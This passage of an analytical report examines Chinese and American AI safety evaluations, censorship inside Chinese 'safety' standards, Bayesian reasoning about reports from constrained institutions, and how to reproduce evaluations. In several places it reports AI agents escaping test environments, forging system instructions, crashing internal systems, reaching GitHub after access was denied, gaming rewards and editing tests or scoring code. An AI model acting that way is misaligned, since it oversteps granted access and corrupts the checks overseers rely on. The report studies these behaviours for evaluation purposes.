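| MiniMax-M2.1, MiniMax | 0.153 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, ByteDance | 0.075 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct, Moonshot | 0.063 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| Grok-4, xAI | 0.012 | 92.2% | 79.2% |

The American models were not uniformly better or worse than the Chinese ones. Claude and GPT-5.2 were the most capable attackers, while ByteDance's Doubao was the best at changing votes. The persuasion results come from models talking to other models, so they are weak evidence of how easily the same systems would sway a person.

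The cyber results contain mistakes that a careful reader can find without rerunning the tests. The text says that no model got past a firewall, but the results show one success in three for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. The discrepancy matters most for MiniMax-M2.1, whose overall score would fall from 0.153 to about 0.086 without that success. The text also calls Seed-OSS the worst performer, although Kimi K2 and Grok-4 scored lower.

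The scoring rule doesn't fit the results either. With seven pass-or-fail network challenges, every score in that group should be a multiple of one-seventh, or about 0.14, yet three models scored 0.05. Perhaps the laboratory gave credit for individual machines without saying so.

Careless editing seems a better explanation for these problems than political pressure. The paper's conclusion refers to seven models, but its results cover ten, which suggests that some sentences were left over from an earlier edition. The errors also don't consistently favour either country. The laboratory says it logs every action its test agent takes, so it could settle the firewall question by publishing those logs.

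### Independent and private testers

Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers a wider range of developers. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked models from 15 developers worldwide in four risk areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarizes the results. Concordia AI uses existing benchmarks to score models on capability and safety, and tracks an overall risk index. Over a year, the highest index on record rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks.

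The comparison was unfavourable to Chinese developers. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 in a test of 31 jailbreak methods, and only those two kept a low risk index throughout. Risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and later subsided, while the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. Loss-of-control risk also rose sharply for Grok, from the American developer xAI.

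Across the industry, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions in one biological test, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. The loss-of-control results need more caution because Concordia AI uses a question-and-answer test of honesty as an early warning indicator. The indicator is sensible, but a model that answers honestly might still take actions its operator has forbidden.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newer edition, for the first quarter of 2026, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated.

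Private companies in China also test models. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found large improvements, but also cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, published in the state newspaper Global Times, reported both findings. Fangcun's chief executive was careful to add that the results did not reveal problems specific to DeepSeek. He may be right, since testers have seen similar behaviour in American models.

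### What developers publish

Developers disclose much less. Of the 31 published safety test results that SemiAnalysis counted among 857 releases, only nine were available at or before launch. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* adds that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

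The 3.6% figure is a little harsh because, as Arab 48 explains, SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately and did not apply a main model's result to its variants. A company that tested its main model thoroughly and then released nine smaller versions would score 10%. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the number can't show how far behind the Chinese companies are.

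DeepSeek published more than most about R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Its paper in *Nature* that September came with safety tests on public and in-house benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, roughly level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it higher with the company's external risk controls switched on. The lower rating is the relevant one for anyone who downloads R1 and runs it without those controls. The test results came out eight months after the model, so its first users did not have them.

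Some Chinese companies' technical papers from 2026 are surprisingly frank about their models' misbehaviour. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes papers in which Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek report that their AI agents used network access to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek's model also tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems and reached the code-sharing site GitHub after the company had denied it access. MiniMax reported that its models gamed their rewards in mathematics, but did not say whether they had tried to leave the test environment.

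Alibaba also published a comparison in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the test environment to find answers, and Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 tried as well. Alibaba had an obvious interest in showing that a rival did worse, but less reason to include the result for Qwen. The study didn't measure whether any of the attempts succeeded.

Z.ai's case shows how state rules can limit what a willing company publishes. The company published a list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3, all of which it said were already public. It later removed the list, and its website now says that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. Colville connects this to Beijing's rules on disclosing vulnerabilities. Preventing attackers from learning about unpatched flaws is a legitimate aim, but it would not explain removing a list of flaws that were already public.

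### When "safety" includes censorship

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in official usage it also includes the security of the political system. TC260's 2025 governance framework, for example, places "information content risks" alongside chemical and biological weapons. The framework isn't binding, as Sheehan and Singer point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

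The test rules for public chatbots matter more. A set of standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 lists 31 safety risks, according to the China Media Project. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. To launch a model legally in China, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration and meet the standards.

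A set of sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard shows what passing may involve. The questions treat Uyghur cultural preservation as a threat to national unity and human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write the questions. They are not part of the standard, so they are good but indirect evidence of how officials would apply it.

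The China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 named none and instead praised the government's work for ethnic groups. Qwen3 recommended some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. Judged by the sample questions, the first two answers would probably count as safer. CAISI's 2025 test of political narratives could well have counted the same kind of answer against the model, so the two governments could grade the same behaviour in opposite ways.

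This can distort a total score. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 questions, 400 on political content and 600 on hazards such as weapons and fraud. Model X follows the party line on all 400 political questions and handles 500 of the hazard questions properly, so it scores 90%. Model Y handles all 600 hazard questions properly but loses points for answering half the political ones frankly, so it scores 80%. Model X ranks as safer even though it failed 100 hazard questions and Model Y failed none. Readers can correct for this only if the tester publishes a separate score for each category.

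Even a separate score can be hard to interpret. CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning involved "sensitive categories" and called this a new kind of content security risk. Readers can't tell from the figure alone whether "sensitive" means bomb-making, criticism of the party or both.

The binding rules put less emphasis on dangerous capabilities. An early draft of a TC260 testing document mentioned AI deception and biological weapons as long-term risks, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, but the first draft of the national standard based on it did not. SemiAnalysis found that the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities. So a Chinese developer has to test whether its chatbot respects core socialist values, but doesn't have to test whether it helps someone build a weapon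 or escapes human control.

Censorship doesn't contaminate every Chinese safety score. Political content isn't among the five areas in Shanghai AI Laboratory's latest report or Concordia AI's four areas. Readers need to check what each score contains.

### Diplomatic display or competent research?

Some of this work may exist mainly to improve China's standing abroad. Singer and colleagues think the government probably supports CnAISDA mostly to take part in global discussions, which fits with the network's lack of staff and money. Companies' safety promises also look weak. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed commitments modelled on an international set agreed in Seoul. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

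The test reports are harder to dismiss as being for show. They name Chinese models, include results that embarrass the developers and use methods that foreign researchers recognize. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its 2025 evaluations with Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. Concordia AI reported that the GPT and Claude families had the best safeguards, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to flatter Chinese industry. A government may fund research to gain a place in international discussions and still get sound research.

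But bad results for Chinese companies are weaker evidence of researchers' freedom than they first appear. An official who wants tighter regulation might welcome proof that DeepSeek's safeguards are poor. Warnings about loss of control are also weaker evidence than they appear, because researchers who work on this subject are following the leadership's stated concerns. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In September, Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, warned in a Central Party School newspaper of an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl.

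Published findings that embarrassed the state would be better evidence, such as a report that a police surveillance system misidentifies people or that the required political training makes models less truthful. None of the institutions described here is known to have published such a finding. Their work on the technical subjects they do cover looks competent but unevenly edited, and it deserves the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

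### Open, limited and missing subjects

The published record suggests roughly where the limits lie.

| Subject | What is public | Publication seems |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack skill, persuasion, deception, self-replication | Named results from Shanghai AI Laboratory | Free |
| Loss of control | Official frameworks, party newspapers, Concordia AI's scores | Free, and officially encouraged |
| Hallucination, jailbreaks, unsafe coding | Regular CAICT results, mostly without model names | Free on the subject, limited on names |
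| Biological and chemical risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 report and Concordia AI's scores; few results from developers | Limited |
| Software flaws found by AI models | State databases, after Z.ai removed its own list | Limited |
| Military AI | Set aside in the World Internet Conference's report | Absent |
| State surveillance and the harms of censorship | No known tests from these institutions | Absent |

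The reason for a gap is often unclear. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), to which CAICT and several large developers contributed, acknowledges that military AI poses serious risks but excludes it as outside the report's focus. A civilian body in any country might do the same, and military laboratories everywhere keep most of their testing secret. For surveillance, however, there is direct evidence of suppression: the law professor Lao Dongyan's posts were deleted, and Wang describes state media attacks on her.

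An institution may have run a test without publishing the result. DeepSeek says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, which may have produced unreleased results. Shanghai AI Laboratory may have left biological and chemical tests out of its latest edition because it ran none, because the results hadn't changed or because it thought them too dangerous to publish. CnAISDA is the clearest case of testing not being done, since Singer and colleagues examined its structure and found few signs that it had taken on any domestic testing role.

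## How much should a report from a constrained institution change a reader's mind?

The weight of a report depends on what the institution would have published if the truth had been different. If officials would have released the same reassuring report about a dangerous model, it tells readers nothing about the danger. Most cases fall between that extreme and an honest report, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, helps to work out where. In its odds form, the rule is:

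odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the report if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The report makes the claim more likely if this ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the ratio is 1, the report doesn't change the odds.

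### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. An honest tester issues reassuring reports on 90% of safe models and, because tests miss things, on 20% of dangerous ones. It issues adverse reports on the rest. A reassuring report has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for the claim that the model is dangerous. It lowers the odds from 0.43 to about 0.095, which is a 9% chance. An adverse report has a ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and raises the chance to about 77%.

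Now suppose officials rewrite half of all adverse findings as reassuring ones. The table shows the results of both policies for 1,000 models, 300 of them dangerous and 700 safe.

| Policy and report | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this report is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, reassuring | 60 | 630 | 9% |
| Honest, adverse | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| Half rewritten, reassuring | 180 | 665 | 21% |
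| Half rewritten, adverse | 120 | 35 | 77% |

A reassuring report now lowers the chance only from 30% to 21%. An adverse report is as informative as before. The officials removed half of the true alarms and half of the false ones, so the true-alarm rate is still 8 times the false-alarm rate.

That last result holds only if officials rewrite true and false alarms at the same rate. If they rewrote three-quarters of the true alarms and a quarter of the false ones, perhaps because the true ones were more embarrassing, an adverse report would raise the chance to only about 53%. If they could rewrite only borderline findings without being caught, the remaining adverse reports might be more reliable than an honest tester's.

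Readers seldom know what share of adverse findings officials rewrite, but for a single report they can average the possibilities. A reader who sees a 10% chance that officials rewrite half of adverse findings, and a 90% chance that they rewrite none, should expect 5% to be rewritten. A reassuring report then lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of danger to about 10%, almost as low as an honest report would, so mild suspicion is a poor reason to ignore it.

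Suspicion matters more when reports accumulate. Suppose the reader sees a 50% chance that the institution is honest and a 50% chance that officials rewrite every adverse finding. The first reassuring report lowers the reader's estimate that the model is dangerous to 21%, as in the table. A second one, from a fresh test of the same model, lowers it only to about 20%, whereas two reports from a tester known to be honest would lower it to 2%. The second report adds so little because officials who would rewrite one adverse finding would rewrite the next one too. A report from a body outside their control would be much stronger evidence.

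### When silence is bad news

Officials can also withhold a finding instead of rewriting it. Suppose readers know that a test took place, and the institution publishes every reassuring result but no adverse ones. Silence then follows 80% of tests on dangerous models and 10% of tests on safe ones. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8, which makes it as strong a sign of danger as an adverse report. A published reassuring report is as strong a sign of safety as one from an honest tester, because officials have not changed it.

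If the institution withholds everything, silence is equally likely for safe and dangerous models, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of danger stays at 30%. The halt that officials reportedly ordered at CAISI in June 2026 would fit this case only if it applied regardless of the results.

Readers often don't know whether a test took place. If the institution tests one model in four and withholds only adverse results, silence about a model raises the chance of danger to just 34%, because most models without a published result were never tested.

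*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows why a seller with good news might have to disclose it. In its example, a seller has a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie about the number, but can be vague. If the seller says "at least six", a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

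Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts but not misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

In a simple case of the argument, sellers have quality scores from 1 to 5, all equally likely. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would gain by revealing their scores. Buyers would then expect an average of 2 from the remaining silent sellers, so those with a 3 would reveal theirs. That would leave an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers with a 1 would have no reason to reveal their score.

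Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes none of the others is better than the worst one reported. Suppose an institute says it ran ten comparable safety tests and had room to publish three, with pass rates of 95%, 92% and 88%. By Milgrom's reasoning, a reader should assume none of the other seven had a pass rate above 88%.

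### When silence means less

This argument rests on assumptions that often don't hold in AI testing. Teaching notes from Duke University (2025) list two of them. The first is that the person disclosing always has the information and everyone knows it, but a testing body may not have examined the model at all. The second is that disclosure has no downside, but publication can do harm if the details would help an attacker.

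The reader also needs to know which result the institution would consider good news. In *Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence can be the safe choice for someone who is unsure what the audience wants. A high score for cyberattack skill might please a defence ministry and alarm a regulator, so a laboratory that needs the support of both might prefer not to publish it. Bond and Zeng also cite evidence that restaurants with the best hygiene ratings don't display them, while those with slightly lower ratings do, to stand out from worse ones. A well-regarded institute might likewise feel less need to publish good results.

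*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reviews other explanations for silence. A seller might avoid collecting information so that nobody can later demand it, and a testing body that expected to have to publish its results could likewise avoid running the test. A seller with good news may also keep quiet because disclosing it now would make silence harder to explain later, when the news is bad.

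Jin and colleagues removed these complications in a laboratory experiment and still found that players withheld information more often than theory predicts. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders couldn't lie, and both players knew the rules. In theory, receivers should have guessed 1 whenever a sender stayed silent, but most receivers consistently guessed higher. Senders with middling numbers therefore had less reason to reveal them.

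A testing body could help readers interpret its silence by publishing how often it releases each kind of result. When the experimenters told receivers what share of senders had revealed each number, guesses improved and senders disclosed more. Telling receivers only the average number that senders had revealed had no such effect. A testing body could report, for example, that it had released 18 of 20 reassuring results and 3 of 10 adverse ones. Readers could then estimate a likelihood ratio for its silence without seeing any withheld result.

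The theory also assumes that the person who knows the result decides whether to publish it. In a constrained institution, an official may block a result that the tester wants to publish. Silence is then better evidence of the official's aims than of the tester's, and the official may have reasons unrelated to the model, such as a dispute with another agency.

### Statements against interest

In law, a statement against interest is a claim that damages the person making it. People seldom invent such claims, so these usually deserve more trust than claims that help the speaker. The adverse reports in the worked example are of this kind. Officials wanted fewer of them, so they are unlikely to have invented the ones that survived.

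When an institution tests a rival country's model, officials may instead welcome an adverse finding and dislike a reassuring one. Suppose they rewrite half of all reassuring findings as adverse. With the same tester, 90% of dangerous models and 55% of safe ones then receive an adverse report. The ratio of those rates falls from 8 to about 1.6, so an adverse report raises the chance of danger only from 30% to 41%. A reassuring report keeps its ratio of 0.22 and still lowers the chance to 9%.

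By this reasoning, CAISI's favourable remarks about GLM-5.2 deserve more trust than its unfavourable ones would without supporting data, and Chinese testers' criticisms of Chinese models deserve more trust than their criticisms of American ones. But this is only a starting point, because good data can make an adverse report on a rival's model convincing regardless of what officials wanted.

An institution's interest can also be hard to identify. Shanghai AI Laboratory gave American models its two highest cyberattack scores. Readers could take this as praise for American engineering or as a warning about American products. A testing body also has its own interests. If its budget grows when people are frightened, an alarming report about a domestic model is less clearly against its interest, even if the report annoys the government. An institution might also admit a small fault to make its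 other claims more believable. Readers should therefore ask who would lose from the finding and whether they could have stopped it.

### How large the distortion can be

Nobody has measured what share of AI test results officials rewrite. Economists have measured distortion in official growth figures, using satellite data as an independent check. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared governments' reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP) with the growth in night-time light visible from space. The study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary.

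Martinez tested whether the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. He did this rather than only checking whether autocracies reported more growth than their lights suggested, because their economies might use less light for other reasons. He found that reported GDP did rise more in autocracies, and estimated that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

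The gap alone doesn't show that anyone lied. Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, an earlier draft from April 2018, offers more direct evidence. The gap was larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments had more to gain from a good figure. It appeared in investment and government spending, which statisticians calculate largely from the government's own information, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which household surveys or trading partners can partly confirm. It also did not appear in countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing data.

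There are several reasons for caution. Satellite readings are noisy, and *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* reports that the relation between light and GDP varies somewhat with a country's income and economic structure. Growth figures can also be wrong without political pressure. *Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?* (2021) points to weak statistical offices, outdated methods and large informal economies. Martinez tested several of these explanations and found that they did not account for the gap, but he could not rule out every one. His draft also cites studies that found no manipulation of China's figures, or found that China understated its growth. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The draft, which covered fewer countries and years, estimated that the most autocratic governments multiplied growth by between 1.15 and 1.3.

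The 35% figure should not be applied to AI results, because it is an average across many governments and a poor guide to any one report. Officials can also nudge a growth figure upwards by degrees, while an AI report often ends in a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The pattern across GDP components is more useful. Distortion appeared in the figures that outsiders could not check, so a reader might reasonably trust an institution's score for a downloadable model more than its score for a model that only the institution can access.

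The growth figures also show that distorted data can still be informative. If a government always multiplied true growth by 1.35, a reader who knew this could divide by 1.35 to recover the true figure, but this wouldn't work if the distortion were irregular.

### Differences within one country

Chinese air-quality data show how much distortion can vary under a single national government. For years, local officials measured the pollution on which their superiors judged them. Cities scored better if they had more "blue-sky days", when the air pollution index stayed below 100. Local officials therefore had a reason to report a bad day's index as just under 100.

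*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined daily pollution readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. If officials reported honestly, the number of days at each pollution level should change smoothly around the cut-off for a "blue-sky" day. In about half the cities, it changed abruptly there for PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide showed no such break. This fits the suspected motive, because PM10 was usually the pollutant that kept a day from counting as blue-sky. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* had already reported a break at the cut-off in data from 37 large cities.

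Ghanem and Zhang call their results only "suggestive evidence of manipulation", since they had no independent measurements for all these cities. Their test would also miss a city that took 20% off every reading, because its figures would still change smoothly at the cut-off. And a break there doesn't mean that most of a city's data are false. In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (2020), Ghanem, Shen and Zhang estimated that Beijing manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days, depending on the year.

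A change in how cities reported their data allowed a stronger test. From 2012, the central government connected monitoring stations to a system that sent readings directly to it and to the public. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average reading after automation. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump, so the air probably hadn't become dirtier overnight. The equipment that measured PM10 was also unchanged.

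The design has weak points. Half of the cities in the first wave automated before their deadline, so officials could have picked a convenient date. To address this, Greenstone and colleagues also ran the analysis on only the cities that switched on the deadline. The new system also required at least 20 hours of readings for a daily PM10 figure, up from 12, which could have changed the averages even if the earlier readings were honest. The satellites measured monthly haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so they are only a rough check on ground-level readings.

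The estimates for individual cities are the best argument against judging data by country of origin. Greenstone and colleagues found statistically significant under-reporting in 33 of 74 cities. In 12 of these, the jump exceeded 75 micrograms, more than twice the overall average. A reader who distrusted every city equally would have trusted the data from the worst cities too much and the data from many others too little.

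The central government was a political authority too, and in this case it wanted more accurate data and had the power to get them. Outside pressure helped. In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing had begun posting hourly readings of finer particles, which were typically higher than the official figures. The embassy was hardly neutral, but the jump in China's own readings after automation made doubts about the earlier data harder to dismiss. Respiratory Therapy's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes a later comparison in five cities that also found significant differences between readings from local stations and from US diplomatic missions.

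Automating air-quality monitoring did not end cheating. Police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors, among other sabotage, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). Automatic records from an AI test would have a similar weakness, because someone could change the prompt or the model before the recording began.

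AI testing has no equivalent of a satellite that measures every model's danger from outside, and it produces too few results for these statistical methods. For instance, a tester might want a model to stay below Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines, but 13 models are far too few to reveal suspicious bunching beneath them.

### When every result is favourable

Clinical trials offer a closer parallel to AI reports, since each ends in a verdict. In the 1990s, researchers examined abstracts of trials in the Medline database that compared a treatment with a control. Reviewers judged each trial's outcome blind and recorded its country separately. Among 405 trials of treatments other than acupuncture, the treatment did better than the control in 99% of those published in China, 97% in Russia or the Soviet Union, 95% in Taiwan, 89% in Japan and 75% in England. No Chinese or Russian trial found a treatment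 ineffective. Every acupuncture trial from China, Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan was positive.

Political control can't be the whole explanation. Japan was a democracy throughout the period, yet all its acupuncture trials were positive. Authors and journals everywhere prefer positive results, and the countries may have tested different treatments. The reviewers also worked from abstracts, which may emphasize positive results more than the full papers do. *Direction and impact of language bias in meta-analyses of controlled trials* reports that 41.7% of trials published in languages other than English had statistically significant results, against 31.3% of those in English, a milder difference that can arise without state control. The non-English trials also tended to be smaller and less rigorous.

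Whatever the cause, uniform verdicts limit what a reader can learn. Suppose 60% of the tested treatments work and every trial leads to a published verdict. If 99% of the verdicts are positive, a positive verdict can raise the chance that a treatment works to at most 0.60/0.99, or about 61%. If 75% are positive, the maximum is 80%. Similarly, if 30% of AI models are dangerous and a tester publishes a verdict on every model, 99% of them reassuring, a reassuring verdict can't lower the chance that a model is dangerous below about 29%.

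That limit disappears if the institution withholds unfavourable results instead of changing them into favourable ones. Each published verdict may then be honest, and the missing reports are the warning sign. But a tester can also repeat a test until it gets the answer it wants. In the worked example, a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a single honest test. If the tester runs five independent tests and publishes only one pass, the chance that it will have a pass to publish is 67% (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). The published result would then lower the chance of danger only to about 22%, although it was accurate. Readers therefore need to know how many tests the institution ran as well as the published result.

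### Grading one report

A reader can turn this reasoning into a rough grade for a single report.

1. Write down one specific claim, such as "this model can't complete this kind of attack", and how likely it seemed before the report.
2. Estimate how often an honest tester would publish this result if the claim were true, and how often if it were false. A weak test gives two similar figures, and no amount of integrity will fix that.
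3. Decide which result the responsible officials would have preferred. Consider whose model it is and who could have blocked or changed the report.
4. Choose a low and a high estimate of how much they interfered. Base both on evidence about this institution and subject, such as a deleted page, a dismissed official or past results that outsiders confirmed.
5. Reduce the high estimate for any part of the report that outsiders can check, especially if officials knew this before publication.
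6. Find out how many tests the institution ran and how many it published. If it won't say, include the possibility that it chose the most convenient one.
7. Calculate the answer with both estimates and compare them with the decision at hand.

In the worked example, a reassuring report leaves a 9% chance that the model is dangerous if nobody interfered, and a 21% chance if officials rewrote half of the adverse findings. A company that accepts any risk below 25% could use the model without knowing whether officials interfered. A hospital with a limit of 10% would need another test, preferably from someone those officials can't overrule.

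## Can outsiders repeat the evaluations?

Outsiders can repeat many of CAISI's tests of Chinese models, because anyone can download most of those models. They can't fully repeat the comparison with American models, which CAISI tested through special access, and they can't run the tests that CAISI keeps private. Other groups that have tested the same models mostly agree with CAISI that the Chinese ones are behind, but they disagree about how far, largely because they measure different things.

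### What a repeat needs

A checker first needs the exact model. A name like "GLM-5.2" isn't specific enough, because developers often also offer a compressed version that stores each parameter in fewer bits. The compressed version is cheaper to run but may be slightly less accurate. CAISI tested the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 rather than the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to its own users.

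The exact prompt matters too. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. CAISI's report doesn't make clear whether the other models got the same prompt, which a checker would want to know before comparing them on mathematics.

The language of the questions can change a result. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about political topics in Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. Someone who repeated the Chinese test in English could easily conclude that CAISI had exaggerated.

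For longer tasks, the checker also needs the limit on each run and the agent program, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens for some tests. Tokens the model writes count in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and all text it reads, new or reread, counts at a further 2%. If a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 500,000 are new, its weighted total is 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000, about half the limit. A checker who counted every token equally would have stopped the run long before that point.

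Scoring rules can change a result even more. Kimi K3's entire 32% score on ExploitBench came from partial progress. It never gained full control of a target, so a checker who counted only complete takeovers would report 0%. The treatment of repeated attempts also matters. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts scores 30% if the tester averages them, but 83% under Shanghai AI Laboratory's rule, which counts a pass if any of five attempts succeeds (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83).

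Finally, the checker needs the transcripts, the full record of what the model read, wrote and did. NIST warns that models can find unintended ways to solve a task, and notes that the testing organization METR saw some modify the tests or the scoring code to raise their scores. Without the transcripts, a checker who reran such a test might well get the same score and take it as confirmation. Transcripts also let outsiders grade the answers again without running the model. That would be useful for CAISI's safeguard tests, in which other AI models judged whether each answer complied with a harmful request. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives most of the settings a checker would need, but no transcripts.

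### What each kind of access allows

Downloadable weights give a checker the most control. The developer can't change the model between tests, and the checker can run it as often as the hardware allows. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 this way, on rented cloud servers. To check that it had set the models up properly, it first reproduced some of the developers' scores, including those on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is sensible, but a model can answer short questions correctly and still have a fault that appears only in long tasks with tools.

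Outsiders without powerful hardware can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one full attempt at "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices. A university could afford ten attempts with either model, at about $12 or $460, but it would need UK AISI to give it the simulated network.

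But a hosting company may run the model badly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, warns that errors in a host's set-up can slightly lower a model's performance and are hard to detect. The results of testers with private questions may be the most exposed to this problem, because these testers often use outside hosts to keep the questions from the developer.

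Outsiders can test a model themselves, but the design of their tests can limit what they learn. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent audit, tested the model in two set-ups and published logs. In one, the developer hosted the model, with reasoning on and the provider's filter active. In the other, an outside company hosted the official weights, with reasoning off and no such filter. Because the host, the reasoning setting and the filter all changed together, the audit couldn't show which of them was responsible for any difference in results.

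Outsiders can repeat less of an evaluation when they have only paid access to a closed model. The developer controls the model version and the filters, and can change either. A customer who repeated CAISI's capability tests would be testing with the system-level safeguards on, and might record a refusal as a lack of capability. CAISI's safeguard tests are closer to repeatable because CAISI ran them on the publicly available versions, but the customer would still need CAISI's questions, which are private.

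With no access at all, a checker can only look for contradictions in the published figures. This can still be useful. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 hacking challenges, with a margin of 2.9 points. The usual formula for a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, gives the same margin:

√(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) ≈ 0.029

GLM-5.2 has two different published scores on ExploitBench. CAISI's own report gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July gives 24%. If the later score has a similar error, the gap is about two standard errors of the difference, so it could be due to chance or a small change in the set-up. The joint assessment doesn't explain it. Kimi K3 scored 32%, so it ranks above GLM-5.2 whichever score is used.

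### CAISI's results

CAISI has published five known evaluations of Chinese models, with varying amounts of detail.

| Chinese models and date of publication | American models compared | Tests | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks, public and private | Results and a methods report |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Eight capability benchmarks; political content in four languages | Scores, with methods mostly by reference to the DeepSeek report |
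| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Nine capability benchmarks, two of them not public | Scores, settings, token limits, hardware and statistical model |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Nine capability benchmarks; private tests of security and safeguards | The same, plus error margins and safeguard settings |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with UK AISI | Top models not named | ExploitBench and "The Last Ones" | Number of attempts, token limit and average results |

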